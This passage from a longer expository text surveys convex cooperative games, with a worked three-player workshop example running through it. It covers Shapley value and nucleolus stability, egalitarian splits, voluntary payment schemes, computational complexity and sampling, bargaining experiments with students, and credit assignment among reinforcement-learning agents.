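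The nucleolus can fail this test even in convex games. Sonmez (1993), in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, gives a four-player example. Single players earn nothing, pairs earn 1, players 2, 3 and 4 together earn 5, the other groups of three earn 2, and all four together earn 6. Before player 4 joins, players 1, 2 and 3 each receive 2/3. After player 4 joins, the nucleolus gives player 1 only 1/2, because it splits the 1 that player 1 adds to the group of the other three equally between player 1 and that group. Under the Shapley value, player 1's payoff rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Sonmez also proves that the nucleolus is population monotonic when players share the cost of a runway.

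Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, apply the idea to insurers, firms and governments that share large losses. They mention a Caribbean catastrophe insurance pool that has admitted countries in stages. A new country may reduce the total cost of risk and still leave existing members worse off if they have to bear too much of its hurricane or earthquake losses. In their game, a coalition's worth is what its members save by pooling their risks instead of bearing them separately. If every member uses a convex risk measure, meaning that the risk of a mix of two positions is never higher than the average of their risks, then every coalition has a non-empty core.

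The Shapley value and the nucleolus can both reduce a member's payoff when such a pool grows, so these games aren't always convex. This can happen when an entrant is a substitute for an existing member. In the glove market, for instance, the Shapley value gives the only owner of a right glove 1/2, but 1/6 once a second right-glove owner arrives.

Blier-Wong and Lauzier study two rules that a pool could write into its contract without knowing who will join later. One divides the savings in proportion to the risk each member brings. The other prices each member's risk as a market of the current members would. Neither rule always protects existing members, but they find conditions under which each does. The market rule protects them, for example, when all the losses rise and fall together and members use certain common risk measures. The proportional rule protects them when the risk becomes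 less variable relative to its size as the pool grows. Sometimes only one rule protects them, so the choice depends on the kinds of loss the pool covers.

### The most equal stable split

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, imagine a society whose members believe in equality but will leave if they can do better elsewhere. Under the Lorenz criterion, one split of a total is more equal than another if its poorest player receives at least as much, its two poorest players together receive at least as much, and so on, with at least one of these amounts strictly larger. This criterion leaves many pairs of splits unranked.

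Under Dutta and Ray's rule, a coalition that leaves must divide its earnings by the same egalitarian principle, so it has fewer threats than in the core. They prove that every game has at most one egalitarian split. Some games have none, including the glove market where only player 1 has a left glove. A pair that leaves with player 1 must divide its earnings of 1 equally, so player 1 has to receive more than 1/2 to prevent a departure. Any such split can be made more equal by moving player 1's share slightly closer to 1/2, so none is the most equal.

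In a convex game, the egalitarian split always exists, lies in the core and is more equal than every other split in the core, including the Shapley value. The procedure for finding it starts with the coalition that has the highest worth per member, taking the largest if there is a tie, and pays each member that average. It then treats the remaining players as a new game, in which a coalition's worth is the worth it adds by joining the players already paid, and repeats until everyone is paid.

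In the workshop at t = 61, the full group has the highest average, so each player receives 20.33. The core constraints matter more in an example adapted from Dutta and Ray. Three people with 17, 15 and 12 in money share the cost of a public good, such as a park. Each unit costs 1, and y units are worth 2√y to each person. A group of k people does best to buy k² units, for a net gain of k², so the game is convex. All three together buy 9 units, worth 6 to each of them, and must raise 9 in taxes.

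| Person | Money | Payoff alone | Tax, Shapley value | Payoff | Tax, egalitarian split | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 18 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 17 |

The Shapley value taxes everyone equally, whatever they own, which Dutta and Ray call extremely regressive. Their rule raises person 1's tax until that person would be just as well off alone. If person 1 had 1,000, the tax would still be 5, because a higher tax would put the split outside the core.

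The egalitarian split also depends on income from outside the game. If A, B and C have private incomes of 10, 5 and 2, it gives each 26 in total at t = 61. Their gains from the workshop are then 16, 21 and 24, instead of 20.33 each. Under the Shapley value, private income doesn't affect these gains. Which is better depends on whether the players want to share only the proceeds of the workshop or to reduce the differences between them.

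According to Hokari's *Population monotonic solutions on convex games*, both rules are population monotonic on convex games, meaning that no existing player receives less when new players join.

### Getting players to join in order

The arrival story behind the Shapley value assumes that players accept their places in the order. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies whether they would accept them if each were paid on arrival. At each stage, a draw picks one of the players still outside, who can enter at once or let another outsider, chosen at random, go first. A player who waits may get another chance later, and everyone must join in the end. Lim calls a payment scheme fully voluntary if no player ever gains by waiting when the others always enter as soon as they are drawn.

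In the workshop at t = 61, C earns nothing by entering first. If C lets someone else go first, A or B enters with equal probability, and C is then equally likely to enter second or last. C receives 61 by entering last, but only 24 by entering second after A, or 31 by entering second after B. The average is 42.5 if A goes first and 46 if B does, so C expects 44.25 by waiting once. C can guarantee 61 by refusing every offer until the others have joined. A and B also prefer to wait.

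| Player | Enters first | Waits once, then accepts | Waits until last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 26.25 | 37 |
| C | 0 | 44.25 | 61 |

Lim proves that in every convex game that is not additive, some player gains by waiting at some stage. A player's contribution never falls as others join, and in such a game at least one player's contribution rises at some point. By waiting, that player may enter after the rise and cannot lose. Convexity, which makes the final split stable, therefore also gives players a reason to wait for a later place. In games where contributions shrink as the group grows, every player is content to enter immediately.

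The problem lies in the timing of payments, and Lim removes it without changing the final split. Each player has an account for every coalition they might belong to, and the accounts in each coalition add up to its worth. When someone joins, each member receives the change in their account. Each player's payments then add up to their account in the full group, whatever the order of arrival, so nobody gains by waiting. The final split is the Shapley value if the accounts in the full group equal it.

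Each coalition's accounts can be its own Shapley value, as in the earlier table. If the order is C, A, B, the payments at t = 61 are as follows.

| Arrival | Worth added | Paid to A | Paid to B | Paid to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 37 | 2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 61 | 14 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

C still gets nothing on arrival but later receives part of what A and B add. No payment in the table is negative, because these accounts are population monotonic. Other accounts can produce any other split of v(N), but some members may have to pay money back when a newcomer arrives.

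Many voluntary schemes lead to the same split, and Lim selects the one that differs least from payment on arrival, measured by the sum of squared changes. When a coalition's worth is the square of its size, payment on arrival gives three players 1, 3 and 5. Under Lim's scheme, each newcomer gives 1 to every player already there, so everyone ends up with 3. The scheme doesn't always equalise pay. If the three players add 0, 4 and 5, they end up with 3, 3.4 and 2.6. A player who could enter first is indifferent, since waiting also brings 3 on average, and a player who could enter second prefers that to entering third.

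A group may not be able to use such flexible payments. Lim also considers a rule under which the existing members must share equally whatever the newcomer doesn't receive. The final split then results from the voluntary scheme of this kind that is closest to payment on arrival, instead of being fixed in advance, and it can be outside the core.

Lim's example is the unanimity game in which players 1 and 2 earn 1 together and player 3 adds nothing. The game is convex, and every core split gives player 3 nothing. Neither player 1 nor player 2 wants to enter before the other, so whoever enters first has to receive part of what the other adds. If player 3 has already entered, the rule gives player 3 an equal part. The final split is (11/24, 11/24, 1/12), which is outside the core because players 1 and 2 together receive 11/12 but could earn 1 without player 3. In the glove market, which is not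 convex, the same rule gives (7/12, 5/24, 5/24), which is closer to an equal split than the Shapley value of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Forbidding negative payments moves the split even closer to equal, to about (0.52, 0.24, 0.24).

One could add the core conditions to the rule, but Lim leaves open when they are compatible with equal sharing among existing members. The model also assumes that everyone eventually joins and that players lose nothing by waiting. If earnings lost value over time, players would have less reason to wait. If players could stay out permanently, an early entrant would risk waiting for partners who never come.

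## Computing the split and checking that it is stable

The core and the Shapley value both depend on the worth of every coalition. A game with n players has 2^n − 1 nonempty coalitions and n! orders in which the players can arrive.

| Players | Worths | Orders of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 2.7 × 10^32 |

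The Shapley formula avoids listing the orders, but for 30 players it still has about 537 million terms per player.

A single worth can also be hard to compute. In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) study players who pool their budgets to buy indivisible items, so finding each worth means solving an optimisation problem. They computed all 262,143 worths for 18 players in about 35 minutes, and estimate that 30 players would take about 130 days.

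Algorithms can avoid this work by looking up the worths of only some coalitions, or by working from a short description of the game, such as a list of links between players. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

### Finding one stable split

In a convex game, the marginal vector for any order of arrival is in the core, so one order is enough to find a stable split. Calculating the vector takes n worths, which for 30 players means 30 of about a billion. This works because convexity limits what the other coalitions can earn. In a game without any known structure, any unchecked coalition might earn more than its payoff, so one can't be sure that a split is stable without checking every coalition.

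A core split can be hard to compute even when the game has a short description. Camacho (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, notes that for most kinds of game it is NP-hard to find a core split, or even to decide whether one exists. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Finding the least core is also NP-hard for some scheduling games with congestion.

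The split from a single order can be harsh, as in the workshop at t = 61, where the order C, A, B leaves C with nothing. Someone who wants a more central split can look for the least core or the nucleolus. For convex games, *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* gives a method that finds the least core value in at most 2n − 2 rounds, or 58 for 30 players.

The same work then computes the nucleolus by fixing some payoffs and solving a smaller game for the remaining players. Meinhardt (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, argues that this procedure may end at the wrong solution. The nucleolus remains a solution when one passes to the smaller game, but so do other solutions, including core splits.

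The nucleolus of a convex game can still be computed despite this objection. In 2001, Faigle and colleagues published a polynomial-time method for games in which the kernel and the core intersect in a single point, as they do in convex games, but it relies on a procedure prone to rounding errors. Meinhardt prefers to look for the kernel directly by solving a series of linear equations, which typically takes about n + 1 steps.

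### Estimating the Shapley value

Some games have a shortcut for computing the Shapley value, such as dividing a runway into stretches. For others, one can draw orders of arrival at random and average their marginal vectors. In any game, this average approaches the Shapley value as one draws more orders.

In a convex game, the estimate is also in the core, however few orders one draws:

- Every marginal vector of a convex game is in the core.
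- Every average of core splits is in the core.

At t = 61, for example, suppose someone draws the orders A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. The marginal vectors are (0, 37, 24), (0, 0, 61) and (30, 31, 0), and their average is (10, 22.67, 28.33). This differs noticeably from the Shapley value of (14, 17.5, 29.5), but it is stable. B and C together receive 51, more than the 31 they could earn without A, and A and C together receive 38.33, more than the 24 they could earn without B.

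At t = 46 the game is not convex, and an estimate of the Shapley value can be unstable even though the value itself is stable. Two of the six orders give unstable splits, so an estimate from a single order is unstable with probability 1/3. An estimate from two orders is unstable with probability 2/9.

The guarantee also requires everyone's payoff to come from the same orders. Suppose at t = 61 we estimate A's payoff from the order CAB, B's from CBA and C's from ABC. The estimates are 24, 31 and 61, which add up to 116.

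Stability says nothing about how close the estimate is to the Shapley value. That depends on how much a player's contribution varies from one order to another. In a convex game, the contribution always lies between the player's solo worth and what the player adds to everyone else. Let r be the difference between these two amounts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, an estimate from m orders misses the player's Shapley value by more than a with probability at most

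2 exp(−2ma² / r²).

Drawing r²/(2a²) × ln(2n/q) orders is therefore enough to give all n players' estimates an error of at most a, with probability at least 1 − q. Here r is now the largest range of any player's contributions. Suppose 30 players have contributions that vary by up to 61, and we accept a 5% chance that some estimate misses by more than 1. Then about 13,200 orders are enough, which means looking up at most 396,000 worths. Without convexity, a player's largest contribution could be to any coalition, so we wouldn't know r in advance.

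An error of 1 matters more to a player whose Shapley value is 2 than to one whose value is 200. *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, 2012) therefore gives a method that, with high probability, keeps the error within any chosen percentage of each player's value. The method applies to convex games that are also monotone, meaning that a coalition's worth never falls when someone joins. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of players and the accuracy required.

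These two conditions help because they guarantee that each player's Shapley value is at least 1/n of M, the largest contribution that player can make in any order. Each player arrives last with probability 1/n, and by convexity then contributes M. By monotonicity no contribution is negative, so the player's average contribution is at least M/n. By another standard bound, sampling 3n ln(2n/q)/p² orders keeps every estimate within a fraction p of the true value, except with probability at most q. For 30 players, an error of at most 10% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 64,000 orders.

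Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can match this accuracy, and that an efficient method of this kind needs the game to be both convex and monotone. Without convexity, a player's only large contribution may be to a few coalitions that the sample misses. In voting games where players have different numbers of votes, for example, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a player's Shapley value is 0. Without monotonicity, positive and negative contributions can almost cancel, so a small error may be a large percentage of the Shapley value.

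Liben-Nowell and colleagues consider monotonicity a mild assumption for convex games. Subtracting the members' solo worths from each coalition's worth makes any convex game monotone, because each player then adds 0 to the empty coalition and at least 0 to any other. The percentage error then applies to what players gain over working alone.

### Checking a given split

A proposed split x, perhaps from a contract or a negotiation, is stable if no coalition S has a negative margin x(S) − v(S). In a convex game, this margin is a submodular function of S, because x(S) is the sum of the members' payoffs and v is supermodular, so an algorithm can find its minimum in polynomial time. The empty set has a margin of 0, so the split is stable exactly when the minimum is 0. If the minimum is negative, the algorithm also finds a coalition that would gain by leaving.

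A single coalition with a negative margin is enough to prove that a split is unstable. In a convex game, every stable split is a weighted average of at most n marginal vectors, and writing it that way gives a short proof that it is stable. At t = 61, for example, the nucleolus (15, 18.5, 27.5) is the midpoint of (30, 0, 31) and (0, 37, 24), the marginal vectors for the orders B, C, A and A, C, B. Anyone can confirm that it is stable by looking up the worths along those two orders.

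Without convexity, a split can be easy to calculate but hard to check for stability. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, showed this for graph games, in which a coalition's worth is the total weight of the links between its members. The Shapley value gives each player half the total weight of their links, so computing it takes only a few additions. According to *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), Deng and Papadimitriou also showed that the nucleolus of such a game is the same split, if players may receive less than their solo worths.

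When no link in a graph game has a negative weight, the game is convex and it is easy to check whether a split is in the core. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* describes how Deng and Papadimitriou turned this check into a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can pass through a network of pipes. Drange's *Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* lists three questions that are NP-complete when negative weights are allowed: whether a given split is outside the core, whether the Shapley value is outside the core, and whether the core is empty.

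The last two questions have the same answer in a graph game, because the Shapley value is stable whenever any split is. It is unstable exactly when some cut, meaning a division of the players into two groups, has negative total weight on the links between the groups. The example with the engineer and the two designers who quarrel has only three cuts, few enough to check by hand. Fifty players have about 563 trillion cuts, and finding the one with the lowest total weight is a version of the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

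NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and one can still check many games in practice. Lee and colleagues start with a few coalitions and find a split that satisfies them. They look for the coalition with the largest shortfall, add it to the list and repeat. This search is also NP-complete for their pooled budgets, but a single optimisation problem can choose both the coalition and its purchases. With 30 players and limits on pooling, their program divided the players into stable groups after calculating only 766 of the roughly one billion coalition worths. In an hour, it came within 1% of the highest total that such a division could earn.

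One can also check a random sample of coalitions. The method is to choose a split that gives each sampled coalition at least its worth minus a common allowance, with the allowance as small as possible. The aim is for the same bound to hold for all but a fraction δ of the coalitions outside the sample, and *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) calculates how large the sample must be. The required size grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, and as 1/δ².

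This works for any game, but it gives a weaker guarantee than sampling orders in a convex game. With 20 players, a split that satisfies 99% of coalitions may leave more than 10,000 dissatisfied, and just one of them can break up the group.

### Testing whether a game is convex

Most of these shortcuts work only if the game is convex. With 30 players, testing convexity two players at a time means checking about 117 billion inequalities. Checking a random sample of them may show that a game is not convex, but it can't prove that the game is convex.

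The test becomes much shorter if no coalition of more than three players has a dividend. For two players i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the pairwise inequality says that these dividends must not add up to less than zero:

d(i, j) + the sum of d(i, j, k) over all members k of S ≥ 0.

The strictest case for a pair i and j is the coalition S of exactly those players k for whom d(i, j, k) is negative, so each pair needs only one check, and 30 players need 435 checks. In the workshop, A and B have a dividend of 0 and the three players together have a dividend of t − 55, so the check for A and B requires t to be at least 55. The conditions for A and C, 24 + (t − 55) ≥ 0, and for B and C, 31 + (t − 55) ≥ 0, are weaker.

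If coalitions of four can also have dividends, whether adding player k makes the sum smaller may depend on who else is in S. Finding the strictest case then requires considering players in pairs, much as in the search for a negative cut. Crama proved that testing such games for convexity is NP-hard, and Gallo and Simeone proved a stronger version. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* extends this to games with dividends for coalitions of up to any fixed size above four. It also shows that some convex games of this kind have no short proof of convexity unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

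People therefore usually know that a game is convex because of where it comes from, as with bankruptcy, airport and sequencing games.

### When worths are uncertain

A firm may have to estimate what a team can earn from results that vary from day to day. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner who tries one coalition at a time and each time sees a random result between 0 and 1. The learner wants to find a split in the core of the game defined by the average results. The paper assumes that the average for the full group is known.

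A stable split cannot be learned reliably from a limited number of observations if the core is too thin. Suppose two players earn 1 together and an average of 0.5 each alone. The only stable split is then (0.5, 0.5). If the averages were 0.501 and 0.499 instead, the only stable split would be (0.501, 0.499). Observations from the two games would look almost identical, but no split is stable in both. Tran and colleagues prove that whenever the core has a lower dimension than the set of all splits, no algorithm can guarantee a stable split with a probability above 80% from a limited number of observations. Convexity alone is therefore not enough to make a stable split learnable, because the game in this example is additive and every additive game is convex.

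They therefore assume strict convexity with a minimum step ς, meaning that a player's average contribution rises by at least ς whenever the coalition grows. The core then has an interior, but a single marginal vector is a corner of the core, so a small error can push it outside. Their algorithm estimates the marginal vectors for n orders of the players and takes their average, which lies further inside. It collects observations until the possible errors are so small that the average must be in the core, and it does not require ς as an input.

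The choice of orders affects how much error the average can tolerate. The workshop at t = 61 isn't strictly convex, but its core has an interior, so it can illustrate this.

| Orders | Average of the marginal vectors | Smallest margin of any coalition |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A and the two orders one swap away | (28, 22.67, 10.33) | 2 |
| A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | (18, 12.33, 30.67) | 12 |

For an order and its neighbours (first row), Tran and colleagues prove that O(n^15/ς^4) observations are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For rotations of one order (second row), the bound falls to O(n^5/ς^4) if the chosen corners are far enough apart. Simulations suggest that they usually are, but this is difficult to verify in the worst case.

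Both bounds are polynomial but very large. In the simulated games ς is about 0.1/n, so with ten players the bounds are of order 10^23 and 10^13. In these simulations, which cover two to ten players, the number of observations grows at roughly the same rate as the smaller bound. Nobody has proved how many observations are necessary, so much better algorithms may exist.

Approximate stability is easier to achieve. Suppose that every estimated worth is within η of the true one, that the full group's estimated worth is exact, and that the estimated game is convex. Any marginal vector calculated from the estimates then gives each coalition at least its estimated worth, so no coalition falls short of its true worth by more than η. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proves a result of this kind. It also proves that if the true game is convex but the estimated one may not be, the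 shortfall is at most four times a measure of the difference between the two games.

### Payoffs in whole numbers

Some payoffs cannot be divided into fractions, such as the seats shared by parties in a coalition government or the kidney transplants shared by hospitals in an exchange programme. In a four-player game where each coalition earns 1 for every separate pair it can form, the only core split gives each player 1/2, so there is no stable split in whole numbers.

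Convex games with whole-number worths avoid this problem, because their marginal vectors are in the core and consist of whole numbers. The Shapley value is usually fractional, and rounding it can take it out of the core. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which players 1, 2 and 3 together produce two units, and players 4 and 5 together produce one. Under the Shapley value, players 1, 2 and 3 get 2/3 each, and players 4 and 5 get 1/2 each. If the three units went to the players with the largest fractions, players 4 and 5 would get nothing, although they can produce a unit by themselves.

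The method first gives each player their Shapley value rounded down, then hands out the remaining units one at a time. Each unit goes to the player who lost the largest fraction in rounding, among those who still add at least one unit to the others. After each unit, the method recalculates what the remaining players can claim. In the example, players 1 and 2 get a unit each. Player 3 then adds nothing to the others, so the last unit goes to player 4 or 5.

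Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in convex games with whole-number worths, the method always produces a split that is in the core and gives every player their Shapley value rounded up or down. No other whole-number split with these properties is closer to the Shapley value. The method can't always treat symmetric players alike, since if two players produce one unit together, only one of them can receive it.

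The guarantee fails if smaller coalitions can have fractional worths. If each of n players earns 1/2 alone and larger groups earn no more than the sum of what their members earn alone, then at least half the players must receive nothing in a whole-number split, although together they could earn at least n/4 on their own.

The players may instead want the most equal whole-number split in the core, a counterpart of Dutta and Ray's egalitarian split. Deo-Campo Vuong's *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026) adapts a greedy method that finds this split in polynomial time. The method gives out one unit at a time. Each unit goes to the player who has the least among those who can take it without pushing any coalition S above its limit of v(N) − v(N∖S). In the workshop at t = 61, two players end up with 20 and one with 21.

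Deo-Campo Vuong mainly considers units that arrive in rounds. Each round is a new convex game, and nobody knows what will follow. In each round, choosing the split that makes the running totals as equal as possible is the best strategy against the worst possible sequence, for every standard measure of equality.

### Pooled budgets: how often the Shapley value is unstable

Lee and colleagues also tested how often the Shapley value is stable in games not designed to be convex. In their experiments, each player can buy some of 50 items, at most one of each. Each item is available to a player with probability 1/2, and its profit and cost are random. A player's budget covers 30% of the cost of the items available to that player, and groups combine their budgets.

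Games in which players pool money to buy items need not be convex. Suppose three players have 2 each, and the only item costs 4 and earns 4. Any two players can afford it, so the second player to join a group adds 4 to its value and the third adds nothing.

The experiments use one game for each even number of players from 2 to 30 under each of two pooling rules. Full pooling lets a group buy as many copies of an item as it has members with access to it, while restricted pooling lets it buy half as many. A solver then divided the players into groups to maximize total profit, requiring each group to have a non-empty core. This produced 146 groups with at least two members.

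The Shapley value was stable in 118 of the 146 groups, or 81%. It was stable in 100 of the 102 groups with restricted pooling, but in only 18 of the 44 with full pooling, where groups tend to be larger.

| Members | Groups | Shapley value stable | Largest shortfall, as a share of the group's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 98 | none |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 0.145% |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.057% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.130% |
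| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.049% |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.232% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.201% |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.078% |

The 98 pairs inflate the overall figure of 81%, because with two players the Shapley value divides the gain equally, which is always stable when the core is non-empty. Among the 48 larger groups, the Shapley value was stable in 20, or 42%, and in none of the 17 groups with seven or more members. The solver also chose only groups with a non-empty core, so the results don't show how often the Shapley value would be stable in a random group. There was only one game for each setting, so the figures for the larger sizes are based on very few cases.

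The shortfalls were small, at most 0.232% of what the group earns. One group of four earned 2,790. Its Shapley value, rounded to (761, 566, 693, 771), was unstable, while its nucleolus, (763, 560, 691, 776), was stable, though no player's payoff differed by more than about 6. Lee and colleagues recommend the nucleolus for groups that pool fully. But if leaving a group costs even a quarter of a percent of the group's earnings, no coalition in these experiments would gain by rejecting the Shapley value.

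## Dividing rewards among people and software agents

In a convex game the Shapley value is stable, but people may not choose it. Researchers have tested whether they do by paying students to bargain over games designed to be convex. In a team of programs, the task determines what each coalition is worth, so the designers first have to check whether the game is convex.

### Students bargaining over convex games

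In *An experiment on the Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) had 176 students in Osaka bargain over four convex four-player games. In one game, player 1 adds nothing to any coalition. Players 2, 3 and 4 earn 20, 20 and 30 alone. Players 2 and 3 earn 45 together, players 2 and 4 earn 55, players 3 and 4 earn 60, and all three earn 100. The Shapley value gives players 2, 3 and 4 payoffs of 28.33, 30.83 and 40.83, and player 1 nothing.

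The students used one of two procedures, each of which should lead rational players to the Shapley value on average. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a randomly chosen player proposes a split and leaves the bargaining if anyone rejects it. In Winter's 1994 procedure, players take turns naming the payoff they want, and a player whose demand is compatible with earlier ones can immediately form a coalition. Each player does best by demanding what they add to the players who have not yet spoken. Winter's theory covers only strictly convex games, in which players gain by waiting for everyone.

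Both procedures favour whoever goes first. To remedy this, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein suggested in 2001 that players bid for the right to propose. Each player offers a payment to each of the others, and a player's net bid is what they offer minus what the others offer them. The player with the highest net bid pays the others and then proposes a split. In the example, player 2 should offer 5.83 each to players 3 and 4, because each of their Shapley values is 5.83 higher when player 2 takes part. If everyone bids this way, all net bids are zero, and the payoffs are the same whoever wins.

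| Procedure | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposer, if the draw picks player 2 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Demands, in the order 2, 3, 4 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Bidding, whoever wins | 28.33 | 30.83 | 40.83 |

All three splits are stable, but many groups in the experiment never reached a split for everyone. The full group formed in 61.9% of cases with a random proposer and in 40.1% with demands, even when Chessa and colleagues did not require player 1, who contributes nothing, to join. With demands, groups failed mainly because players closed a smaller coalition before the fourth player had spoken. When the full group formed, average payoffs were closer to the Shapley value with demands than with a random proposer. In Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*, adding a second round of demands made little difference.

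Bidding for the right to propose did worse than choosing the proposer at random, although in theory it gives the Shapley value every time. In *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022), 80 students played four games with bidding and 84 played the same games with a random proposer. The full group formed in 67 of 160 cases with bidding and in 97 of 168 without it, though the difference was not statistically significant within any single game. In the two games with a total of 200, groups with bidding earned 75% and 79% of the total, against 86% and 87% without. First proposers who had won the bidding claimed on average 38% more than their Shapley value, about twice the excess claimed by randomly chosen proposers, and the other players often rejected such offers. Chessa and colleagues suggest that winning the bidding made proposers feel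 entitled to a larger share.

The following table gives the average payoffs in the groups that formed the grand coalition. Game 2 is the example above, and game 3 is the sum of games 1 and 2.

| Game | Split | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapley value | 22.08 | 23.75 | 23.75 | 30.42 | yes |
| 1 | Random proposer | 23.88 | 25.63 | 24.56 | 25.93 | yes |
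| 1 | Bidding | 23.93 | 25.00 | 24.86 | 26.21 | yes |
| 2 | Shapley value | 0 | 28.33 | 30.83 | 40.83 | yes |
| 2 | Random proposer | 11.07 | 26.07 | 27.73 | 35.13 | no |
| 2 | Bidding | 22.18 | 23.45 | 25.55 | 28.82 | no |
| 3 | Shapley value | 22.08 | 52.08 | 54.58 | 71.25 | yes |
| 3 | Random proposer | 45.88 | 51.32 | 49.72 | 53.08 | no |
| 3 | Bidding | 50.76 | 49.18 | 51.18 | 48.88 | no |

In game 1 an equal division is in the core, so the result is weak evidence about whether stability mattered to the students. Games 2 and 3 give better evidence. Players 2, 3 and 4 could earn 100 without player 1 in game 2, and 160 in game 3, but on average they accepted less. An average of stable splits is always stable, so some of these groups must have agreed on unstable splits.

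The students seem to have preferred equal division to what either theory predicted. In every game except game 2, the payoffs were closer to an equal split than to the predicted payoffs. This preference also made the payoffs non-additive. With a random proposer, player 1 averaged 23.88 in game 1 and 11.07 in game 2, or 34.95 in total, but 45.88 in game 3. It is easy to see that player 1 adds nothing in game 2, but in game 3 player 1 does add something and can more easily claim a full share.

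People with nothing to gain divide rewards in much the same way. De Clippel and Rozen (2013), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked subjects to divide money among three other people after seeing what each coalition of the three was worth. The subjects' choices were roughly a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split.

Older experiments point to the same two influences. As Chessa and colleagues recount, Murnighan and Roth studied a game in 1977 between a monopolist and two weaker players. The monopolist's position was much like that of the only owner of a left glove, who gets everything in the core of the glove market. The results came close to the Shapley value, often with a clear tendency toward equal division. In 1954, Kalisch and colleagues let players bargain freely and found that personalities and even seating positions affected the outcome.

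In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) found that people formed the full group significantly more often when bargaining with fewer rules than when following formal procedures.

### Sharing a team's reward among learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several programs, or agents, learn as a team, they often receive one shared reward, so an agent that did nothing useful gets as much as one that did all the work. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of dividing the reward according to each agent's contribution.

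*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a team's reward among its agents. The worth of a coalition is the total future reward it can expect from its members' current actions, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network estimates how much an agent adds to a coalition, given the actions of the coalition's members and zeros in place of everyone else's. The algorithm samples orders in which the agents could join and averages these estimates to get each agent's share. Training adjusts the estimates until the shares add up to the team's reward, and adjusts each agent's behaviour to raise that agent's share.

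In simulations of the hardest of three traffic layouts, cars using the method avoided all collisions in 87.04% of runs, against 85.33% for the best rival method. On the easiest layout, the method came second, with 93.26% against 93.72%. In a simulated hunt with three predators, the correlation between an agent's credit and its closeness to the prey was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the next best method.

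Wang and colleagues call their games convex and cite Shapley's theorem to show that the shares are in the core. But the condition they state compares only coalitions with no common member, so it is superadditivity. The workshop game at t = 34 satisfies that condition, yet its Shapley value is unstable. The game where pairs earn 3/4 and all three players earn 1 also satisfies it and has no stable split. Wang and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee convexity in applications, but they mean convexity in how the team's reward varies with the agents' behaviour, not convexity of the game.

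The experiments do not test whether the condition holds, and the predator game may not even be superadditive. The team's score at each step is minus the distance between the prey and the closest predator. Suppose the score would be −10 without any predators, and two predators are at distances of 2 and 3. The closer one alone improves the score by 8 and the other alone by 7, but together they improve it by only 8. Predators may still help each other over a whole hunt by cutting off escape routes, so the game as a whole could still be superadditive.

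In *SHAQ*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) extended the method but kept the same condition, which they call supermodularity when discussing the paper's limitations. One of their tests has eight predators and eight prey. Capturing an animal takes two predators and earns 10, and a predator that tries alone receives a penalty. If enough prey are within reach, a coalition can split into pairs that each capture one animal at a time. This game is superadditive but not convex, since the second predator adds 10 and the third adds nothing.

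With eight predators, the total is 40, and equal shares of 5 are stable. With seven, the total is 30, and an equal share is 4.29. Any two predators would together receive 8.57, although they could earn 10 on their own. No other split of the 30 is stable either, because when a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the equal split is stable whenever any split is. Shapley's theorem guarantees a stable split for convex games, but this game is not convex.

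An algorithm of this kind can't detect the difference, because it observes only the reward of the whole team. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that what smaller coalitions would earn is often unknown, and assume that such worths exist. But any division of a total is stable in some game, such as the additive game in which each agent working alone earns exactly its share. So a claim that the shares are stable means little unless the rewards of smaller coalitions have been measured.

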